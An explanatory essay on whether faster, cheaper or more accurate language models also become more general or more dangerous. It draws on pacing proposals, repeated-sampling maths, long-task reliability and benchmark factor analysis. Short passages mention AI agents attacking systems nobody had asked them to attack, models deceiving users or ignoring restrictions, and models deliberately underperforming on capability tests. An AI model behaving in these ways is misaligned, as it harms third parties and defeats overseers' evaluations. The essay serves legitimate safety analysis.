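# Can an AI Model Become Faster and More Accurate Without Becoming More General or More Dangerous?

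## What counts as faster, more accurate, more general and more dangerous

A new language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may answer sooner than the one before it, cost less to run and make fewer mistakes at the work people already give it. It may also do things that no earlier model could do, some of them dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. Because these changes usually arrive together in one release, it is hard to tell whether a developer could make a model faster, cheaper and more reliable without also giving it new abilities.

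The answer matters most to people who want to slow AI down without giving up its benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, but that this need not mean halting training or technical progress. His position assumes that some technical progress adds little to capability. If that is right, society could go on improving today's models for years while stopping short of more general ones. A July 2026 commentary in Semafor made the related claim that current capabilities, given enough data centers, would be enough for years of innovation and growth even if development of the most advanced models stopped.

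Forecasters face the same question when they consider a pause in AI development. Charlie Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, imagined a world in which large training runs stop but teams can still make small updates to existing models, write better software around them and use data centers more efficiently. Guthmann asked how much economic growth and capability growth the world would lose over one year, five years or longer. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, would have companies spend all their computing on serving customers. The group listed as one of this option's biggest pitfalls that people would keep finding ways to run the models more efficiently. That would hardly be a pitfall unless the efficiency gains led to new abilities, in which case capabilities would keep growing during the pause.

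People who try to write such rules struggle to define their terms. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, counted any computing that improves capabilities as "capabilities" work, but conceded that a crisp definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, found the boundaries too fuzzy for a perfect measure and preferred to err on the side of restricting harmless work. Part of the difficulty is that "better" and "more dangerous" each cover several things that can change separately.

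### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. It reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. To write a reply, the program computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, so a reply of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand rounds.

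Training sets the model's weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers then refine the model. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to copy worked examples, such as a large collection of medical scans with correct readings. In reinforcement learning, the model tries answers and developers reward the good ones, using an automatic check or human judgment. This works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

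All of this uses training compute, the computing done once to produce the model. Inference compute is the computing done each time someone uses the finished model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, and use takes about two per weight for each token the model reads or writes. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Writing a 5,000-token reply would take about 10¹⁵, so training would use as much compute as six billion such replies. A popular model can write that many, which is why developers work so hard to reduce the compute each reply takes.

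Developers have three common ways to reduce the computing resources that an existing model needs. Quantization stores the model's weights at lower precision. Storing them at 4 bits each instead of 16, for example, shrinks a 200-gigabyte model to 50 gigabytes. Pruning removes the parts of the network that seem to matter least. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot directly extend the most advanced abilities, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it can help them spread faster.

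Inference compute can improve accuracy as well as speed. Many current models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and a longer trace often gives a better answer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared two models on a set of graduate-level science questions. The model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match the other's score, about fourteen times the roughly 111,000 tokens the other model used. Beyond some point, extra tokens did not improve the weaker model's score. That limit may be shifting, since Tillman (2026) reported in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving when they use more compute on a task than they ever used on one in training.

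Anyone who makes tokens cheaper can keep the saving or spend it on longer reasoning, getting better answers for the old price. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call improvements that do not depend on a better base model "non-model gains", and include extra computing at the time of use among them. They argue that rules focused on the model itself work less well as these gains grow.

### Four kinds of gain

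Suppose a company has a model that answers tax questions. It takes 20 seconds and 2,000 tokens to answer each question, and it gets 80 out of 100 right.

The company might move the model to faster chips, so that the same 2,000 tokens arrive in two seconds. The weights and output stay the same, so this is the purest case of an efficiency gain, which is any change that lets a model do the same work in less time, with less computing or for less money.

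Alternatively, the company might train the model to reason more briefly, until it gives the same answers after 400 tokens instead of 2,000. This is also an efficiency gain, but the training changes the model's weights, so it may affect other answers too. The model might answer tax questions the same way but medical questions better or worse, and the company would have to test it on both to find out. Quantization and pruning raise a similar doubt, because they usually aim to produce the same outputs faster but change the numbers the model uses to compute them.

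With more practice on tax problems, the model might come to answer 95 out of 100 correctly, which is higher accuracy on the tasks the company trained it for. Finally, the company might build a model that does better on tax and also on chemistry, Portuguese and tasks nobody trained it for. Only this last gain is by definition a gain in generality. We need experiments to find out whether the other gains also make a model more general.

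Training a model on tax might teach it careful arithmetic that also helps with chemistry, or it might crowd out other skills. The essay *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (2026) argues firmly that training data drive progress field by field and that little carries over. It estimates that a model trained only on biology, with the whole budget of a leading general system, would likely gain a factor of 10 to 100 in that field and would be very unlikely to become good at AI research as a side effect. These are guesses, and the essay offers no experiment to support them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does describe capabilities as "jagged", with leading systems excelling at some hard tasks and failing at easier ones. But this supports the essay less than it seems to, because a model can be very uneven and still improve at everything each time its developer improves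 it at anything.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality as expected performance across a range of tasks. Let *Q* be a pool of tasks, some possibly more common than others, and let *f*(*t*) be a model's score on task *t*, from 0 to 1. The model's generality is the average of *f*(*t*) over tasks drawn from *Q*. The paper contrasts this with the usual practice of scoring models on a fixed list of benchmarks. To illustrate the difference, it describes engineers who build robots to play sports, where an engineer who assumes that only handball and badminton matter gets a robot that excels at both but fails at polo.

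A model's average score over a pool of tasks can rise even if it has improved at only one kind of task. If tax questions make up 1% of the pool, raising the score on them from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the average by 0.0015, but few people would call the model more general. The average should therefore leave out the trained tasks and count only out-of-distribution tasks, which differ in kind or difficulty from those in training. The choice of pool also matters, because almost any gain in tax will look general if the pool is full of problems that resemble tax law.

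Dhar and colleagues point out that two models can have the same average score even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore also plot success against difficulty, and treat a model as more general when its successes lie close together on that scale, with a clean decline after the easier tasks. This helps in comparing models of similar strength but can mislead when their strength differs, because a weak model that solved only the very easiest problems would score as highly general. From here on, generality means the range of different tasks a model does well, including tasks outside its training.

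### Three parts of danger

Danger also has three components. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause serious harm if someone used it, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. A propensity is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, for example whether it refuses a harmful request, deceives its user or ignores a restriction. Access is how many people can use an ability and how much of it they can afford.

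The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI), draws similar distinctions. It sorts the sources of large-scale risk into capabilities, propensities and a broader group that it labels "affordances" and other sources. The broader group includes computing power that lets a model work faster, rapid inference and the number of users, so the code lists speed as a source of risk separately from capabilities. The propensities include a lack of reliable performance, so by that measure a more accurate model is safer in one respect.

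The parts of danger multiply each other, so a harmful propensity is more dangerous in a more capable model. One of Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a swarm with the same propensities and greater capabilities could have caused a catastrophe.

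A lower price can make a model more dangerous even if its capability and propensity don't change. For example, a model might find a usable flaw in a certain program in 2% of serious attempts, refuse nine out of ten requests to try, and cost $10 per request. An attacker with $1,000 can send 100 requests. About ten get past the refusals, and if each request is an independent draw, the chance of finding at least one flaw is about 18%. If the model becomes ten times cheaper and nothing else changes, the same $1,000 pays for 1,000 requests, about 100 of them get through, and the chance rises to about 86%. An attacker with $100 now has the 18% chance that previously required $1,000.

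Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that misses a flaw once will often miss it again, so the true rise would probably be smaller. Defenders pay the same lower price and can use the model to find and repair flaws first. The example also shows why people can argue over whether the cheaper model is "more capable" without settling the question, since it is no more capable per request but gets more done per thousand dollars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further and counted speed alone as one form of superintelligence.

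Under the Code, a company may skip the independent outside evaluation of a new model if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed assessment. This requires three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to come about. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the old one's, within a negligible margin. And there must be no known difference in capabilities, propensities, affordances or other characteristics that could be expected to raise the risk materially. The cheaper model in the example would meet the second condition, because its benchmark scores are identical, but could still fail the third because of its affordances.

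### What a decisive test would need

The ideal experiment compares two models that differ only in the efficiency change. Both start from the same weights and have the same tools and instructions. If the change involves training, such as teaching a model to reason more briefly, the comparison model should get an equal amount of extra training that doesn't teach brevity. Otherwise, any difference between the models might come from the extra training alone.

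The researchers would first check the target tasks to confirm that the gain is real. They would then test both models on a wide range of other tasks, including harder ones, and keep all the test questions out of the training data. For dangerous tasks, they should measure capability and propensity separately. To measure capability, they should use a version with as few safeguards as possible and try to get its best performance, since a model that refuses or deliberately underperforms will look less able than it is. To measure propensity, they should test the version that customers would get. The Code asks companies for much of this in their own evaluations, including controls for confounding variables and access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

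A fair test would compare the model before and after the efficiency change, both at an equal number of tokens and at equal cost. The first comparison shows whether the change altered what the model can do with a given amount of reasoning, and the second shows what a user can now get for the same money. The test should report both because a model could perform the same at equal tokens but much better at equal cost.

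Finally, the test has to be large enough to support a finding of "no difference". Suppose each model answers 200 questions and gets about 80% right. If their errors are unrelated, chance alone could put either model ahead by nearly eight percentage points, so a test that size could easily miss a real change of five. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers question by question reduces this uncertainty, and so does repeating the training several times.

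People outside the companies can run such a test on models whose weights are free to download. They mostly cannot run it on the most advanced systems because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, the public knows little about how developers build them. Two models that a company sells at different prices may differ in size, training data and safeguards as well as in efficiency, so comparing them cannot show which difference explains the results.

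## Theory: how speed and reliability turn into new abilities

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways a mind could surpass human minds. A speed superintelligence would think like a human, but many times faster. A collective superintelligence would consist of many smaller minds working together, and would do best on work that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, just as humans can do much that other animals cannot, even if it were no faster than humans at ordinary tasks.

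*Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post on this chapter from an online reading group, compares the three forms to a baker who works faster, makes more cakes or makes better ones. According to its summary, Bostrom expected each form to be able to produce the others eventually. On that view, a developer who pursued only speed would get quality too, but only after the fast minds had done the research needed to build better minds.

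Some members of the group doubted that speed and quality are so distinct. Someone who searches possible designs, plans or proofs ten times faster may find one that a slower searcher would never reach, which looks like better thinking from the outside. Extra speed also allows more trials of the same experiment, which lowers the error rate. Another member suggested distinguishing the two by how long tasks take. A faster system shortens every task by the same proportion, while a better method can suddenly shorten certain tasks and leave the others unchanged.

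For language models, much of this dispute depends on how much a user gains from extra attempts, because faster and cheaper models let users make more of them.

### What repeated attempts achieve

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A user with a reliable checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, can then pick out a correct solution if there is one.

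| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model has a small probability *p* of solving a hard problem on each independent attempt, it needs about 0.69/*p* attempts for an even chance of solving it. For a user with a fixed budget, making attempts ten times cheaper therefore helps about as much as making each attempt ten times more likely to succeed. To a user who sees only whether the problem gets solved, a cheaper model can seem to have a new ability.

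The formula holds for a single problem but misleads when applied to an average over many. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a set 10% of the time and the other half never. Its average success rate is 5%, but a hundred attempts will solve only half of the set, not the 99.4% the formula gives. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, proved that the formula applied to the average gives an upper limit whenever problems differ in difficulty. Under a common statistical model of difficulty, the share of unsolved problems shrinks in proportion to *k* to the power −*a*, where *k* is the number of attempts, rather than exponentially. If *a* is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. The more problems the model almost never solves, the smaller *a* is and the slower the progress.

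Bay and Yearick also checked whether attempts at the same problem are independent. They used records of a small model that tried each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. The model's success rate on each problem hardly changed between sessions. So when a model seems to repeat its failures, the main reason may be that some problems are much harder for it than others. This supports applying the formula to each problem separately, at least for one model with fixed settings.

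### Choosing an answer without a checker

Most questions don't come with a checker. A common substitute is to return the most frequent answer across many attempts. More attempts make this method more certain to return the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Twenty attempts will almost certainly include the right answer, but the more attempts the model makes, the more likely this method is to return the wrong one. If the errors are scattered instead, so that no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, enough attempts raise the success rate from 30% to nearly 100%.

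In the records that Bay and Yearick studied, the small model was right about 27% of the time on a single attempt. With 256 attempts, the right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but voting produced it for only 45%, and voting improved little after about 64 attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap with a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of mathematics problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best method tested for choosing an answer improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

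A checker that makes mistakes also limits the gain, a result that *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) credits to Stroebl and colleagues. Suppose each attempt is right with chance *p*, the checker accepts every right answer and a fraction *f* of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer that passes. That answer is right with chance *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*), however many attempts the user makes. With *f* at 1%, this chance is 84% when *p* is 5%, but only 9% on a harder problem where *p* is 0.1%. Harder problems therefore need better checkers as well as more attempts, and even programming tests are imperfect. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in one popular set of software faults had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code.

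The quality of the checker probably affects danger too. Someone who attacks a computer system can often see within seconds whether the attack worked, while someone who wants to make a biological weapon may need long laboratory work to learn whether a suggestion was any good. Being able to make many attempts quickly should therefore help the computer attacker far more.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

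Before chatbots became popular, researchers were already measuring how far computing at the time of use can replace training. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The training method, AlphaZero, combines a network with a search through possible moves, so Jones could vary the amount of training and of search during play separately. On a nine-by-nine board, a network trained with a tenth of the compute could play equally well by doing about fifteen times more search.

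Jones had expected search to need less compute than training and was surprised at how evenly one could be traded for the other. Jones's explanation was that search needs to find a good move only for the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. This difference matters for generality because extra search improves one answer and leaves the network unchanged, while extra training improves the network's play in many positions.

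Brown and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each of a number of real software faults. The share it fixed at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with one. With five attempts per fault, the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% with one attempt per fault for $51. A user could match these results only with tests as good as the benchmark's own for identifying the correct fixes.

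More recent models can also benefit from much longer attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the limit on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Scores rose by 11.7 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models and the test used only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. A much higher limit added only 0.3 points on a medical benchmark, and nearly doubling an already high limit added 0.3 points on a software benchmark. On a set of hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

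The same experiment shows how much a checker helps. On Humanity's Last Exam, each model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct in some runs, and got only a neutral acknowledgement in others. The chance to resubmit added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared older and newer models on six benchmarks. On all six, newer models solved tasks that older ones had not. They solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on five benchmarks, and with fewer tokens on four. This suggests that recent progress has been much more than efficiency gains. But the researchers counted a task as within reach if a model solved it in at least two of five attempts. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would meet that threshold only about 8% of the time, and one that succeeds on 60% would meet it about 91% of the time. Some of the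 apparently new abilities may be old ones that have become more reliable.

### Reliability over long tasks

Starting over works well when a task is short, but accuracy at each step matters more when the task is long. If each step succeeds with probability *q*, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the result, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *q*ⁿ. Raising *q* from 99% to 99.9% would show up as a gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it raises success on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%, and on a 500-step task from 0.7% to 61%.

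In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculated the longest task a model can finish at a chosen success rate *s*. It is about ln(*s*)/ln(*q*) steps, where *q* is the model's accuracy on each step. For a 50% chance of success, that gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Each tenfold drop in the error rate lets the model finish tasks about ten times as long. The researchers concluded that tests made of short questions can falsely suggest that progress is slowing.

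In this way, better accuracy alone can let a model finish tasks it has never finished before. This might not make the model more general, since a model that can do a month's bookkeeping instead of a day's is still only doing bookkeeping. But it could make the model more dangerous, because a long intrusion into a company's network may consist entirely of steps the model could already do one at a time, and better accuracy could be all it needs to complete them all.

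Repeated attempts can make up for some lack of accuracy, but only up to a point. A model with 99% accuracy per step finishes a 500-step task about once in 150 attempts, so with 100 attempts and a reliable check of the final results, it has a 48% chance of completing the task. For a 2,000-step task, its chance per attempt falls to about two in a billion, which makes retrying impractical. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step would finish that task in 13.5% of attempts.

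The result changes if someone can check each step as the model goes. If the model gets one independent retry whenever a step fails, its accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.99%, which gives it an 82% chance of finishing all 2,000 steps. It repeats only about 1% of its steps, so most of the extra work is in the checking. Real errors may not behave as these calculations assume.

### How real errors differ from the simple model

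Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and named one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best performer, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success on the whole task within 15 turns. A model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

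To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. Accuracy at the hundredth turn fell as they put in more wrong answers, so a model that sees its own mistakes tends to make more. This happened with larger models too. It did not happen with Qwen3 models that write a reasoning trace before answering, perhaps because they work out each turn from scratch.

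The researchers then looked for the largest number of additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the simple formula held, these results would correspond to about 99.99% and 99.81% accuracy per step, so a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point would produce an eighteenfold difference in task length.

Long tasks are harder than the formula predicts when mistakes lead to more mistakes, and easier when the model corrects them. A model with 99% accuracy that notices and corrects nine in ten of its errors is effectively 99.9% accurate. Checking uses tokens, so cheaper tokens can make some of this extra reliability affordable. But when Sinha and colleagues simply asked models to verify their own answers, earlier mistakes still hurt the models' performance to some extent.

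METR, an organization that tests AI agents, gave them 170 more realistic tasks, many of them in software, and compared their success with the time people needed for the same tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work fits the results fairly well. Under this rule, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. People did better on long tasks than the rule predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from mistakes, but noted that combining results from people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

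Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve. In Hamilton's fit, the risk of failure per minute declines as a task goes on. An agent with an even chance on a one-hour task would succeed on about 35% of two-hour tasks, instead of the 25% implied by a constant rate. But with the typical value in Hamilton's fit, the same agent could do only tasks of about three seconds with 99% success, compared with about 52 seconds under a constant rate. A third curve, which fits the data slightly better, gives a length roughly 20 times Hamilton's, so it is still unknown how long a task these agents can do with 99% reliability.

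Even the declining risk may only be an effect of averaging over different tasks, as Ord noted in a footnote in 2025. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half have one of four hours. An agent would succeed on 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. Its success rate would fall slowly, as if the risk were declining, even though the risk within each task was constant. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success rate against task length cannot even rule out a risk that rises during a task.

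Zhao also tested the same steps in a short task and a longer one. Qwen3-8B did a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. A model from another family showed an even larger drop on longer chains. The largest single cause seems to have been the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A company therefore can't calculate a model's success rate on long tasks from its accuracy on short ones. The broader claim that models can complete longer tasks when they make fewer errors is better supported. In Hamilton's fits, the curve kept much the same shape from older models to newer ones, and newer models improved because their risk of failure was lower throughout.

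### Efficiency in learning and efficiency in running

Whether a faster or more reliable model is also more intelligent depends on what intelligence means. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom's book hardly discusses the word's meaning and uses it in three different senses. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what a system already knows and how much practice it gets. By this definition, a system that performs well only because its developer trained it on millions of similar examples has skill but has not shown much intelligence.

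This kind of efficiency differs from the efficiency gains that developers usually advertise. Imagine a model that chooses each move in a card game in a millisecond, and so costs little to run, but needs 100,000 practice games to learn how to play. Faster chips would reduce that cost further but not the number of games it needs, so by Chollet's definition they would not make the model more intelligent. A model that learned the game in ten games would be more intelligent, even if it took a minute over every move.

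A model can sometimes make up for slow learning with more computing. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Brown and colleagues cite work by Ryan Greenblatt in which the score on these puzzles rose by a similar amount each time the number of attempts doubled. A higher score may therefore come from more computing rather than better learning, which is a good reason to report the amount of computing used alongside any measure of generality.

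A developer that makes a model cheaper to run can also afford to train it more. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts during reinforcement learning, the developer pays for about a thousand attempts to get one success to reward. If each attempt costs a tenth as much, the same budget buys ten times as many successes for the model to learn from. The developer can choose whether to spend the savings on training broader abilities.

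### Whether slow experiments limit fast thinking

*Superintelligence 6*, a later post from the reading group, mentions the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thought cannot speed up progress very much because slower processes will soon hold it back. Bostrom (2009) took nearly the opposite view in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as the later book, and called human brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops.

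They disagree about how much of a project's time goes to thinking. Suppose a research project takes 12 months, with four spent thinking and eight spent waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over eight months. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of the time, faster thinking can speed up the whole project by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). That limit is 1.5 in this example, but it would be 10 if thinking took up 90% of the time.

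The limit assumes that researchers run the same experiments as before, but with more time to think, they might plan better and need only half as many. The project would then take about four months. The objection also matters much more in some fields than in others. Growing cells or testing a drug on patients takes time that more thinking can't remove, while proving a theorem or searching a program for flaws is nearly all thinking. AI research is in between, since it needs both ideas and long computer runs. Slow experiments therefore offer some protection against the misuse of biology but very little against cyberattacks.

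### Abilities a model does not have

The last row of the table above stays at zero however many attempts a model makes. But a language model that chooses tokens at random rarely has exactly zero chance of success, because it gives almost any text some small probability. Brown and colleagues note that a model giving every possible text some chance would solve every problem if it had unlimited attempts. In practice, though, the chance can be too small to matter. If the only right answer is 100 tokens long and the model gives each of those tokens a one-in-ten chance, it will produce that answer on average once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts.

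Brown and colleagues found both cases. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming contest problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. The eight models of the older Pythia family solved none of them, even with 10,000 attempts. The researchers suspected that Pythia's training data contained too little code. One of the smallest Pythia models still improved from 0.27% to 57% on mathematics problems, though lucky guesses may have helped because only the final answer was graded.

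If a model fails a task 10,000 times in a row, we can be 95% confident that its success rate per attempt is below about 0.03%, but we can't conclude that it lacks the ability. A rate below that limit can be negligible for someone who makes 10,000 attempts and still matter a great deal to someone who makes 10 million. Tests of dangerous abilities usually involve far fewer attempts, and ten failures in a row are compatible, at the same confidence level, with a success rate as high as 26%. If a developer tests a model a few times, finds nothing and then makes it a hundred times cheaper to run, the earlier result is weak evidence about what a determined user can now do.

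A faster model with unchanged weights completes more of the tasks it already had some chance of completing, but gains nothing on the others. Training it on the results of the extra attempts can enable it to do tasks it couldn't do before. The Hex networks began by playing at random. AlphaZero used search to find better moves than a network would have chosen alone, trained the network on the resulting games, and then repeated the process with the improved network. The best networks eventually matched a program that plays perfectly. When Jones gave snapshots of the networks more search without further training, their play improved for a while and then leveled off.

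## Benchmark statistics: whether accuracy rises on one task alone

Training can give a model abilities that extra attempts alone would not, but those abilities may be limited to the tasks it was trained on or extend to many others. The largest body of evidence that might settle this is the public record of benchmark scores, which covers hundreds of models and dozens of tests in mathematics, programming, science and other subjects. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the rest. This could be because raising a model's accuracy on one task raises it on all of them, or because developers work on every task at once.

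### What a general factor is

Researchers often study these scores with principal component analysis, which summarizes a table of scores in a few numbers per model. The first number is the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most across models. The second is another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The table below gives invented scores, in percent, for four models on three tests.

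| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law | Average | Mathematics minus coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | +20 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 | −20 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 | −20 |
| D | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 | +20 |

Here the first component gives all three tests equal weight, so it ranks the models by their average score. It accounts for 88% of the variance, which measures how widely the scores spread around each test's mean. The second component is the gap between mathematics and coding, and it accounts for the other 12%. The two together determine every score. Model A has an average of 20 and a gap of 20, so it scored 20 in law, 30 in mathematics and 10 in coding.

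Researchers call a component a general factor when it accounts for much of the variance and gives every test a positive weight. The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence was the reason. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in tests of people.

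If *k* tests have the same spread and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variance is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*. With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5, that is 55%. With many tests the share is close to *r*, so a large first component is mostly a restatement of the correlation and doesn't explain why the scores rise and fall together.

### How much one component accounts for

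Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Most models have no score on most of these benchmarks, so the analysis fills the gaps with estimates based on the most similar entries in the data. The first component captures about half of the variance. All of its main weights are positive, and they are nearly equal for benchmarks as different as graduate-level science questions, code editing and video games.

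The second component is much weaker, and barely stronger than random data would produce. It gives positive weights to agentic tests, in which a model works through many steps in a simulated office, on a computer desktop or in a factory-building game, and negative weights to tests of vision and some very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the lowest is OpenAI's GPT-5. This fits Anthropic's emphasis on models that write software on their own, so a developer's priorities seem to affect what a model is relatively good at.

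Epoch AI later compared 15 benchmarks pair by pair using rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank on one test therefore predicts its rank on a test in a different category almost as well as it predicts its rank on a test in the same category.

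These correlations depend heavily on which models were tested. One benchmark has results for models ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, whose order can easily change from test to test.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a stronger general factor in a larger sample. It used scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its method was factor analysis, which is similar to principal component analysis but is meant to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76.

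The same researchers also adapted three psychology tests for language models. Average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on standard benchmarks. But one part, a set of picture puzzles in which the model must complete a pattern, had a correlation of only 0.09. This might point to a skill that the general factor misses, but the comparison included at most ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

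Shares of 50% and 75% can both be right, because the share depends on the tests, the models and how missing scores are treated. The share also describes a group of models rather than any one model. If every score in the invented table were halved, the first component would still account for 88% of the variance, even though all four models would be much weaker.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

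The general factor should weaken over time if developers are making more specialized models, and Krakauer found signs that it has. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and divided them into four periods. The figures below come from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics and short programming problems.

| Period | Models with all four scores | Average correlation | First component's share |
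|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the peak to companies using much the same method at the time, training larger networks on more data, which improved every skill together. The last period begins with models that write long reasoning traces, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. These models did especially well on hard mathematics and science, but less well on tests that mainly need broad recall.

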